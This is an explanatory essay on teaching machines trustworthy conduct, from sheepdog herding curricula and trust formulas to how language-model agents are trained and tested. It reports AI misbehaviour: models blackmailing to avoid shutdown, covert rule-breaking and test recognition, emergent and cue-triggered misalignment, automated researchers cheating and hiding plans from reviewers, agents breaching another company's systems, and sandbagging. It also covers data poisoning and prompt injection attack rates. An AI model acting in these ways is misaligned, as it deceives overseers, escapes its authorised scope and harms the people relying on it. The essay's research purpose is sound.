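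In *Transparent Machine Education of Neural Networks for Swarm Shepherding Using Curriculum Design* (Gee and Abbass, 2019), the dog learned from a person's example. Gee and Abbass first varied five features of the simulation, such as the number of sheep and the dog's speed relative to theirs, to find out what made herding difficult. They then turned the lessons into a computer game in which a human player steered the dog with a mouse. The elements of the scheme correspond to their study as follows.

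| Element | In the herding study |
|---|---|
| Intent (I) | An artificial sheepdog that can guide a group from one place to another |
| Student (T) | Two small neural networks, one for driving and one for collecting, with a handwritten rule for switching between them |
| Task (K) | With one dog, move 50 to 200 sheep from any starting place to a fixed goal in a field without obstacles |
| Skills (S) | Driving and collecting, which depend on moving, anticipating how sheep react and working out where to stand |
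| Goals (G) | Bring the flock closer to the goal, keep it tighter and succeed more often than a dog trained without the curriculum |
| Lessons (L) | Driving from directly behind the flock; driving from a random position; collecting from directly behind a stray; collecting one stray from a random position; collecting a scattered flock |
| Lesson plan (LP) | 240 games, with flocks of 50, 100 and about 190 sheep and more games for the harder or more important lessons |
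| Formative assessments (FA) | 50 simulated runs at each of several amounts of training data, to see how quickly the dog improves |
| Summative assessment (SA) | 100 simulated runs of the whole task |
| Teacher (R) | Gee, who played 480 games, including those that trained the comparison dogs |

The dog trained on the curriculum succeeded in 32 of its 100 final runs. A dog trained on about the same amount of data from the whole task, without separate lessons, succeeded in 7. Two dogs with smaller networks succeeded in 2 and 7. A dog trained without the curriculum on twice as much data succeeded in 22, and the difference between 22 and 32 could be due to chance. In the formative runs, the success rate also rose about four times as fast with added data under the curriculum as without it.

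The curriculum dog also did better on both distance measures. On average, it brought the flock's centre to within 36 units of the goal, compared with 52 for the dog with equal data, and its furthest sheep was 64 units from the flock's centre instead of 91. Gee and Abbass judged these differences statistically insignificant, with p-values of 0.34 and 0.23. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. But they appear to have divided each gap by the spread of single runs, and an average over 100 runs varies only about a tenth as much as a single run. The usual comparison of two averages gives p-values of about 0.003 for driving and much less for collecting, so the curriculum dog was probably better at both skills than the dog with equal data.

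Some of the improvement may have come from a handwritten rule rather than from the lessons. Gee and Abbass gave the curriculum dog a rule for when to switch between collecting and driving, while the other dogs had to learn when to switch. A fairer test would have given the rule to every dog or to none.

Clayton and Abbass (2019), in *Machine Teaching in Hierarchical Genetic Reinforcement Learning*, taught a dog through rewards instead of examples. They adapted Dick and Carey's model, a ten-step method for designing textbooks and workshops, and broke each skill into parts until they could measure every part mathematically. The collecting reward, for instance, gave the dog points for heading towards the right spot behind a stray and for moving the stray closer to the flock. It took away points at double the rate when the dog moved away from its spot, and at four times the rate when the stray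 got further from the flock. They started with 50 random networks and ran 250 generations, each time keeping the best networks and altering them to make new ones. They revised the rewards when they saw the dogs behave undesirably in these formative runs.

The dogs succeeded 90 per cent of the time at collecting and 80 per cent at driving. When a dog had to learn both at once, the success rate fell to 50 per cent. Clayton and Abbass wrote a simpler reward for comparison, which achieved 20 per cent, but it gave the dog little reason to fetch strays, so it was a weak baseline. They compared ten simulations of each behaviour. If the percentages count successes among those ten, the difference is five successes against two, which could easily be luck.

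The drop from 90 and 80 per cent to 50 matters for anyone who plans to certify a machine skill by skill. If success at one skill were independent of success at the other, the dog would complete the whole job about 72 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8). Clayton and Abbass suggest that the combined task gives the dog more possibilities to search through, and that the rewards for the two skills interact. They also point out that the driving test started with the sheep already together. An invoice agent might likewise pass one test on matching orders and another on spotting forgeries, but fail when a forged invoice matches a real order.

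### Were the dogs trustworthy?

The curriculum dog passes Gee and Abbass's criterion if it does better than a dog without the curriculum. It met that standard on success rate, even though it failed 68 runs out of 100. The criterion was reasonable for an experiment about teaching methods, but a farmer would want to know whether the dog is good enough to use. Under the threshold p > R/(G + R), a dog with a success rate of 0.32 is worth using only if the gain from a successful run is more than about twice the loss from a failed one.

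Even a better dog would have shown only competence. The closest thing to a limit on the dog's conduct in either study was one of Clayton and Abbass's objectives, which required the dog to reach its position without needlessly disturbing the sheep. They deducted points for breaking this rule but did not report separately how often the trained dogs broke it. A dog could therefore have scattered sheep on its way round and still counted as a success. Neither study tested whether a dog would report that a flock was too large for it, because the dogs had no way to report anything.

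Both pairs of researchers argue that dividing the task into modules makes the result easier to understand. If a dog fails to bring in strays, an engineer knows to look at the collecting network. This helps with trust because people can see which part to fix and can test it separately. However, the engineer still has to run tests to learn how the collecting network decides where to run. Abbass and colleagues wanted assessments that mathematics and logic could verify, but 100 simulated runs provide only a sample.

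### Learning values from exposure

Leu and Tang expect a machine's values to come mainly from experience, with fixed rules as a backup. Learning from experience is appealing because rules cover only the cases somebody thought of. A firm might forbid its invoice agent to pay any account it has not paid before. The rule would stop a common fraud, but it would also block payments to every new supplier and miss a forged invoice that uses an account the firm has already paid. An agent that had handled many genuine and fraudulent payments might instead learn to be suspicious of unexplained changes of any kind.

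The herding studies combined rules and experience. Gee used recorded games, not written rules, to teach the networks where the dog should run, so the networks also picked up whatever habits Gee had as a player. Clayton and Abbass wrote down what counted as good herding but left the dog to find the movements that earned points. Values can likewise get into a machine through examples of what the teacher does, including things the teacher never meant to teach, or through rewards for what the designer managed to measure.

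Nobody can inspect the network and see directly what preference the agent has learned. If the designer suspects that it has learned only what its training forgeries looked like, she can reveal the mistake by adding genuine invoices that look odd and forgeries that look perfect, but she has to think of the mistake first. Teaching by exposure to cases therefore also depends on human foresight, though it may require less than writing rules does, because an agent can generalise from the cases it has seen to similar ones.

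Leu and Tang acknowledge that the comparison with schooling is "forced", since today's machines do not learn as people do, and they value it mainly because it is intuitive. Children come to school already caring about approval and fairness, and teachers build on that. A neural network starts without these concerns, so its curriculum must supply everything through data, rewards or the design of the learner.

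### Bad lessons

A machine that learns its values from experience can learn bad values from bad experience. In the 2017 experiment with mislabelled digits, Leu and four colleagues left the false examples in the training set and used a genetic algorithm to find an order for the examples that would limit the damage. Leu and Tang describe the learner as a deep convolutional network, a kind of neural network suited to images.

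The order of training examples matters because what a neural network learns late in training tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. Putting false examples early and true ones late should therefore do less harm than the reverse. The algorithm did not need this information, because it could score each order by how accurate the network became. Leu and Tang use this experiment to support their claim that a teacher can work without knowing how its learner operates.

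Leu and Tang's survey gives no accuracy figures, so it does not show how much the reordering helped. A search by random changes normally finds a good order without proving that it is the best, although Leu and Tang say the algorithm can find an "optimal" training set. The search also needs some correctly labelled images to measure accuracy against, and an engineer who has those can often use them to look for false labels and remove them. Reordering is most useful when the engineer can check a small sample of the data but cannot clean all of it. Even then, it makes the network more robust but not more honest, because a network that sorts digits has no opportunity to break a promise or hide a mistake.

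The false labels in the experiment are a simple case of data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data to change what a machine learns. Singla and Zhu write the attacker's problem as

min over δ and θ̂ of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ + η‖δ‖, subject to θ̂ = A(D + δ).

Here θ* is the model the attacker wants, A is the victim's learning procedure, and δ is the change to the training data. The formula is nearly the same as the teacher's, except that it penalizes the size of the change instead of the number of examples, since large changes are easier to notice. Singla and Zhu describe a spam filter that keeps adjusting to new mail. An attacker sends it specially designed emails until its threshold moves far enough to let certain spam through. A fraudster could do the same to the invoice agent by sending small, odd but genuine invoices until the agent learned to regard that kind of oddity as normal.

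Singla and Zhu argue that understanding the best possible attack also helps defend against it. A defender who knows which examples an attacker would most like to change can have analysts check those first. This defence protects a good curriculum from outsiders, but it cannot show that the curriculum was good to begin with. Abbass and colleagues include choosing a teacher in machine education, but they set no test for the teacher. A buyer therefore needs some reason to trust whoever designed the course and controlled its data.

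### Learning whom to trust

Leu and Tang want an educated machine to be able to trust others as well as deserve trust itself. The invoice agent, for example, receives messages from suppliers, the manager's colleagues and perhaps other software agents, and it will lose the firm's money if it believes the wrong ones.

Researchers have several ways to calculate how far one agent should trust another, and Abbass, Leu and Merrick survey them in their 2016 review. One of the simplest treats every dealing as a promise that the other party either keeps or breaks. Suppose the party has some fixed but unknown probability of keeping a promise, and that before any dealings every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After m kept promises and n broken ones, the beta distribution describes which values are now likely, with parameters

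α = m + 1 and β = n + 1,

and the expected reliability is

α/(α + β) = (m + 1)/(m + n + 2).

A supplier who has kept 8 promises and broken 2 gets an estimate of (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75. The plain proportion is 0.8, but the formula pulls the estimate towards 0.5 because there have been only 10 dealings. With 80 kept and 20 broken, the estimate rises to 0.79. A stranger gets 0.5, and so does a supplier who has kept 10 promises and broken 10, although the agent knows much more about that supplier.

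The agent can tell such cases apart by also calculating its confidence, the probability that the true reliability is within some margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.1, its confidence is about 0.58 for the supplier with 8 kept promises and 2 broken ones, and about 0.99 for the supplier with 80 kept and 20 broken. Marsh, who proposed one of the earliest computational models of trust, dealt with strangers differently. On his scale, 0 means no trust, often for lack of information, and −1 means total distrust. He left out 1 because he thought that anyone who trusted completely had stopped thinking about the situation.

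An agent that has never dealt with a supplier can ask others who have. It adds up their reports of kept and broken promises and puts the totals into the same formula, which works as long as the witnesses tell the truth. Suppose the supplier with 8 kept promises and 2 broken ones has a friend who falsely reports another 90 kept promises. The estimate rises from 0.75 to (98 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 0.97, which passes the 0.9 threshold for small invoices. Some of the models in Abbass and colleagues' 2016 review guard against this by weighting each report by the credibility of its source. If the agent gave the friend's reports a tenth of their full weight, the estimate would be (17 + 1)/(19 + 2) = 0.86, below the threshold. But the agent then needs a way to judge credibility, for example by checking whether a witness's earlier reports matched the agent's own experience.

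The formula's weakest assumption is that reliability stays the same from one dealing to the next. A fraudster can keep fifty small promises in order to break one large one, and after the fifty the agent would estimate his reliability at 51/52, or 0.98. Models that give more weight to recent or important dealings are less vulnerable to this, but they still estimate reliability from past conduct, and what a supplier stands to gain from the next payment may matter more.

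An engineer can build all of these calculations into a machine, whereas Leu and Tang hoped that machines would learn whom to trust by observing the people and machines around them. The 2016 review includes work in that direction. Aref and Tran combined a model of trust with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and found that it could help agents choose partners and respond to changes around them. The review also describes a ready-made assessment, the ART testbed, in which software agents appraise paintings from different eras and can ask each other for opinions about eras they don't know well. More accurate appraisals bring an agent more clients and profit. An agent that does well has probably learned something about whose opinions to use, although its own skill at appraising also raises its profit.

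### A course for the invoice agent

Nobody in this group published a curriculum for an agent like the manager's, but the scheme gives an idea of what one would contain. The task K is to pay the firm's genuine invoices on time and to pay nothing else. The skills in S should include each capability the manager's trust depends on, and each should have its own lessons and goals.

| Skill | Possible lessons | Possible goal |
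|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices to orders | Clean invoices first, then ones with missing or conflicting details | Share of genuine invoices paid correctly |
| Keeping within set limits | Urgent invoices just above the payment limit, where breaking it would save time | No payments above the limit, even under pressure |
| Reporting its own limits | Invoices in unfamiliar formats or languages, mixed with ones it can handle | It refers the cases it would have got wrong and few others |
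| Judging whom to rely on | Messages from honest suppliers, careless ones and impostors | It acts on genuine changes of bank details and refuses false ones |

The herding studies tested skills like the one in the first row. For the other three, the group's argument goes beyond what its experiments have tested. The scheme allows such a course, since S and G can include any skill that someone can teach and measure.

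The goals would also need pass marks that reflect what the firm could lose, such as more than 90 per cent correct on the manager's small invoices and more than 99 per cent on her larger ones. An agent could beat every rival in its class and still miss both marks. The final assessment should also test the skills together, because the sheepdogs did much worse at collecting and driving combined than at either one alone. For instance, it could include an urgent invoice above the limit from an impostor who writes in an unfamiliar format.

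## Does training make present AI agents trustworthy?

Developers now teach language-model agents how to behave as well as how to do tasks. These agents are programs that learn to predict text and can then use tools such as email, web browsers and payment systems. The training has most of the parts the UNSW Canberra group asked for, including a stated intent, lessons and assessments. It has sharply reduced measured misconduct, in several tests to almost nothing. It is less certain how far the good conduct extends beyond the tests, because in some experimental models a small change to the prompt brings the misconduct back.

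### How developers train conduct

A language model first learns to predict a vast amount of text. This gives it most of its knowledge, as well as expectations about how people and fictional robots behave. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that on feedback. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model so that the second scores its answers higher. If the model is being trained to handle invoices, for example, reviewers might prefer an answer in which it questions a doubtful bill to one in which it pays. People are slow and expensive reviewers and cannot always judge expert work, so developers also use AI models to score answers, often against written principles.

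At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, these principles now read less like a list of rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic gives it a "crucial role" in training. An earlier constitution relied on explicit principles and guardrails, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), whereas the new one relies more on judging the situation. Specific guidelines still take priority over general helpfulness, but Anthropic wants Claude to recognise that their purpose is safe and ethical conduct. Leu and Tang had also preferred learned values to fixed rules. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

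To turn a document into conduct, developers have the model practise reasoning about it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its method deliberative alignment. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer gives a model a written policy and a request to which the policy applies, and asks it to reason about the policy before it answers.
2. A judge, which is another model with access to the policy, scores the results, and the developer keeps the good ones.
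3. The developer takes the policy out of the prompts and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it.
4. The model then practises on further requests and earns rewards from a judge that can see the policy.

By the end of training, the model has to recall the policy and apply it unprompted. People don't have to write sample answers, so training examples are easy to produce in large numbers, but their quality depends on the models that write and grade them. Abbass and colleagues' scheme has no test for teachers, which matters more when the teacher is a language model.

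### Lessons in why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of training in good conduct work best. It followed tests in which researchers put Claude 4 and other companies' models into fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute most of Claude's blackmail to a gap in its training. Nearly all its training in good conduct had consisted of conversations, while the dilemmas required it to act through tools.

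Researchers retrained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then measured how often it misbehaved in three invented scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. The amounts are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Added training | Amount | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptations much like those in the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
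| The same temptations, with answers that reason about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | Not stated | 19% |

Training Claude on roughly ten thousand examples of the right action, in nearly the right situation, helped surprisingly little. Adding the reasons for the action helped much more. The most interesting lessons were those in which Claude only advised a user who faced a dilemma, because they changed how Claude acted when it was using tools itself. These lessons did hardly any good when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

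Kutasov and colleagues also took a model that had learned only to predict text and trained it on documents about the constitution, mixed with fiction about AIs that behave well. After some ordinary chat training, its blackmail rate was 19 per cent, compared with 65 per cent without the documents and stories. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, the researchers chose tasks aimed at harmlessness for that stage, so the result is weaker evidence of how months of rewards for finishing jobs would affect the model.

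In the same experiments, training on near-copies of the test lowered the misconduct rate on the test but not on separate audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on such near-copies, and it reached a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. A customer who saw only the two models' blackmail scores would have had no reason to prefer either. Anthropic's staff ran these tests on the company's own models, though the unflattering results for Sonnet 4.5 make the account more credible.

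### Covert actions

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They studied whether deliberative alignment could stop a model from taking covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user or secretly breaking a rule. They wrote a policy against covert action, trained two OpenAI models to reason about it, and tested them in more than 180 settings that differed from the training.

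The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for the model o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. Some covert actions remained, and the researchers found further misbehaviour when they deliberately looked for it.

However, the models sometimes recognised the tests, remarking in their written reasoning that somebody was probably evaluating them. A model took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of being tested, and more when they made it less aware. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from better recognition of tests. In a separate training run that aimed only at capabilities, the model went from showing such awareness in 2 per cent of cases to 20.6 per cent, so models can become better at spotting tests without anybody teaching them to.

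The training probably changed o3's conduct, since recognising tests is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. If training had only made o3 behave perfectly whenever it recognised a test, o3 would have had to recognise about 97 per cent of tests to bring the rate from 13 per cent down to 0.4. The figure of 20.6 per cent is far lower, although it comes from a different run and a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing. Despite the likely change in conduct, 0.4 per cent is probably still too low an estimate of how often o3 would misbehave at work.

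### When one bad lesson spreads

Training can also spread bad conduct further than anybody intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe and extend an experiment they first published in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the set contained a security flaw and did not warn the user about it.

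The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also began to give vicious answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, recommending harmful acts, praising Nazi ideology and declaring that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they conflicted with the conduct its developers intended. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The same training led the newer GPT-4.1 to give misaligned answers about 50 per cent of the time. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

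Their control experiments suggest an explanation. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The difference is what the answers imply about the assistant. Someone who secretly puts flaws in a customer's program presumably wishes the customer harm, and the training seems to strengthen that whole pattern of behaviour. If so, a firm that fine-tuned its invoice agent on years of records in which clerks invented excuses for late payment might make the agent dishonest in other tasks too.

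Other researchers have produced the same effect with different training material. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The researchers then steered the damaged model, which means adjusting its internal activity while it runs, along a direction they had linked to honesty in the original model. Its honesty score rose to 79.4 per cent, but more than a fifth of its answers were still misaligned. Honesty and harmlessness evidently do not always go together, so a good score on one is weak evidence of the other. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage also varies from question to question, and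 that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where it will appear.

Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early would prevent the misconduct. Betley and colleagues measured another model every ten steps and found no clear point at which it had learned the task but not the misconduct. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the misconduct appeared late, after the model had nearly mastered the task. In their experiments, stopping early removed the misconduct and kept 93 per cent of the task performance on average. With medical training data, though, it avoided the spread to untruthfulness in only 67 per cent of cases. Early stopping looks like a sensible precaution, but developers have to check that it works for each task.

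Inspecting training data is not enough to rule out misalignment. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an experiment in which a misaligned model generated only sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every number with a sinister association, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. Since models now generate much of the training data for other models, developers also have to examine the model that produced the data.

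### Misconduct that waits for a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that trying to correct bad training data by adding good examples often hid the misconduct. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they added an instruction to format the answer like a piece of code, 22.3 per cent of the answers to the same questions were misaligned, even with only 20 per cent insecure code in the mixture.

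The cue can be unrelated to computers. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model answered general questions well, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues also retested the effect of training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, which had seemed harmless in the original experiment. GPT-4.1 models trained on this code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the questions came with a note that they were for a class, an average of 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

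Training on good examples reduces misconduct as well as hiding it. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41 per cent of the time with the code-like format, though this was still about ten times the rate without it. These experiments are small and artificial, and commercial developers try to keep such material out of their training data. Some will get in anyway, mixed with far more good examples, and in the experiments that combination produced models with clean test results and hidden triggers.

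### Can machines repair each other?

If researchers can measure a fault, they may be able to automate the search for a cure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of AI agents to work on ten faults, one at a time. Several of the faults bear directly on trust:

- stating something the model privately knows to be false
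- giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance
- exploiting the wording of a goal instead of doing what the user wants
- obeying instructions hidden in the material it is processing

Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on a small open model. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents could read one another's results, and they continued for up to 48 hours. They saw no questions from the tests, and the rules forbade them from training the small model on a stronger model's answers.

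On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

If a model was honest in 60 per cent of cases and training raised that to 90, the method closed 0.75 of the gap to full honesty. Chen and colleagues used three to five such tests for each fault and combined the scores by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed 0.9 of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored 0, whereas its ordinary average would have been 0.6. Castelfranchi and Falcone multiplied the grounds for trust for much the same reason.

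For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a test hidden from the agents. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases they did better in audits where another AI tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. When the agents optimised for one test instead of several, the improvement did not carry over.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for every fault. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the people closed 20 per cent. The comparison was uneven because the people could not test their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The results are good evidence that repeated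 trials help, but much weaker evidence that the agents have better judgement.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model for another chance at a higher score, but in eight cases, about one in every 200 attempts, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but the agents' work still needs review.

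A final experiment came closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent for alignment on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. However, the early version had already received some training in conduct, and Sonnet 5 had spent 60 hours optimising for the same audit.

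The paper first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", a fair correction because the method only works on faults that people can already measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the greater danger lies in work that people find hard to check, where automated research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor machines notice. An invoice agent's honesty about work that nobody has time to review is partly a problem of this kind.

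### Whose instructions count?

An agent that reads documents has to distinguish instructions it should follow from those it should not. The invoice agent should follow the manager's instructions, but not instructions that appear in a supplier's invoice. Security researchers call planting such instructions prompt injection. Leu and Tang asked for machines that can judge whom to rely on, and resisting prompt injection is a modest version of that ability.

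Recent agents have become better at resisting prompt injection, though they differ widely. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces a comparison, apparently from Anthropic itself, of the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded within fifteen attempts.

| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
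| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt against Sol succeeded only 3.1 per cent of the time, but at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded 20 per cent of the time, so much depends on the attacker's persistence. If each attempt had an independent 3.1 per cent chance, the figure for fifteen would be about 38 per cent. The lower figure suggests that Sol resists repeated attempts in some situations and is weak in others. An attacker who found one of the weak situations would succeed much more often than average.

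Whether 2 per cent is low enough for the manager depends on how often anyone attacks. If every large invoice came from a persistent attacker, Opus 5 would miss her standard of fewer than one mistake in a hundred. If one in a hundred did, planted instructions would cause a mistake on about one large invoice in 5,000, assuming that invoices resemble the test cases. According to Schneier on Security, developers are getting much better at blocking particular forms of prompt injection, but nobody can prevent it in general.

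OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 and describes it as significantly more robust to planted instructions than Sol. Buyers have had trouble comparing such claims. VentureBeat examined the documentation for an earlier generation of models and found that OpenAI did not show how attackers' success grew with repeated attempts. Google reported improvement over its previous models but did not give absolute rates.

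As well as ignoring planted orders, an agent must act on genuine requests. Suppliers do sometimes change banks, and an agent that ignored every message about new bank details would be safe from impostors but useless to the firm. Anthropic found a similar tradeoff with Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests on cybersecurity-related coding tasks much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

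### Stable values or fitted behaviour?

These results support two readings of what training does. It may give a model stable values, so that a model that has learned not to deceive people will avoid deceiving them even in situations its trainers never imagined. Or it may teach behaviour fitted to the training situations, so that the model behaves well when enough of the familiar cues are present. The invoice agent would behave the same way in either case until it met a situation unlike those in its training.

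The case for stable values rests mainly on evidence that training transfers to new situations. Training Claude to give advice changed how it used tools, and training on stories unrelated to blackmail reduced blackmail. The automated researchers' methods worked on an unseen test and on larger models. Emergent misalignment is also evidence of transfer, though of harmful behaviour, since models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in unrelated situations.

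The case for fitted behaviour is that models respond to cues that should make no difference, such as whether they are giving advice about a fishing trip or a road trip. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. They also found that the beliefs trained models attributed to Claude differed from those they reported as their own. Anthropic reports that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone. Some good conduct also comes from the setting in which a model is used. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where safety instructions accompany each conversation, than when Anthropic tested it without them.

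Neither reading fits all of the evidence. Training seems to produce tendencies that extend well beyond what was taught, but their strength varies with the setting. Broader training, especially training that includes reasons, seems to make them extend further. People's behavior also varies with the setting. Many honest employees behave worse in a corrupt office, and we don't usually conclude that they have no values. But employers have long experience of which settings corrupt people, whereas the cue that makes a language model behave worse may be as arbitrary as the format of an answer.

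Developers act as if they are still unsure that training gives agents stable values. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by strengthening its alignment training, and it also tightened isolation, network controls and monitoring. It later reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. Yet in September it shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to Reuters had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

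An experiment could distinguish between the readings by changing one thing at a time. Researchers would first vary details that should not matter, such as the agent's name, the answer format or the topic of conversation, while keeping the temptation the same. They would then hold those details fixed and vary something that should matter, such as whether the manager has actually approved a payment. If the agent has stable values, its conduct would depend on the approval and not on the details. If its behaviour is fitted to the training situations, misconduct would rise back towards its level before training as situations became less familiar. In Kutasov and colleagues' scenarios, that would be a rise from about 1 per cent towards 22 per cent.

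The agent would also have to be unable to tell that it was in a test, and its written reasoning would not be enough to establish this. OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring and concluded from the results that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. Finally, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment after extensive further training that rewarded the agent for completing tasks, since this is how developers make agents more capable. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive such training.

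## What does a test show about an agent's capabilities?

A test records what an agent did under one set of conditions, which may differ from the conditions at work. Some tests measure ability, which is what an agent can do, and others measure propensity, which is what it tends to do when free to choose. The invoice agent needs both the ability to recognise a forgery and the propensity to stop and ask when it finds one. If its training had rewarded speed, it could spot every forgery in a test and still pay forged invoices at work.

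Ability and propensity require different evidence. One honest success shows that an agent can do a task, but no number of failures proves that it can't. An agent's propensity to do something is how often it does it, which changes with the situation, so a tester has to watch the agent many times in situations like the ones it will meet. Ability alone isn't enough for the manager, because an agent that can pay an invoice correctly may do so only seven times in ten, and she needs better than nine in ten.

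### Passes and failures

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its goal was to recover a coded form of an administrator's password, and it had to work out how to do so itself. Half of the attempts took less than about 15 hours.

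Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the many conditions AISI attached to this result. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. The network ran automatic protection, but no security team was watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' defences because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The pass therefore does not show that Astra could break into a company with an alert security team. AISI still calls the result a minimum, because a bigger budget or a human helper might have improved it. That minimum holds for what Astra can do to this network, but not to a better-defended one.

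The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. It may lack the ability, or it may have needed more time, better tools or a better prompt. AISI has found that an agent's measured capability changes when it is allowed to use more computing. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. How much these possibilities matter depends on the purpose of the test. If the invoice agent can't read scanned invoices with the tools the firm has bought, the manager can rely on that result, because she wants to know how this agent will do with these tools. A government trying to rule out a dangerous ability can't rely on a failed test in this way, because somebody else may supply the missing tool.

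### Kinds of evidence

Examinations and simulations are only two of the ways to find out about an agent. The main kinds of evidence about the invoice agent would be as follows.

| Evidence | What it supports | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Examination: set tasks with known answers | The agent can do tasks of this kind in this format | The answers were in its training data, the marking is wrong, or it found a shortcut |
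| Simulation: invented suppliers and a pretend bank | How it acts over many steps, including in situations too risky to try for real | The simulation omits something important, or the agent recognises it |
| Supervised work: real invoices, with a clerk approving each payment | Competence on the firm's own cases | The clerk approves without looking, or the agent acts differently once the clerk has gone |
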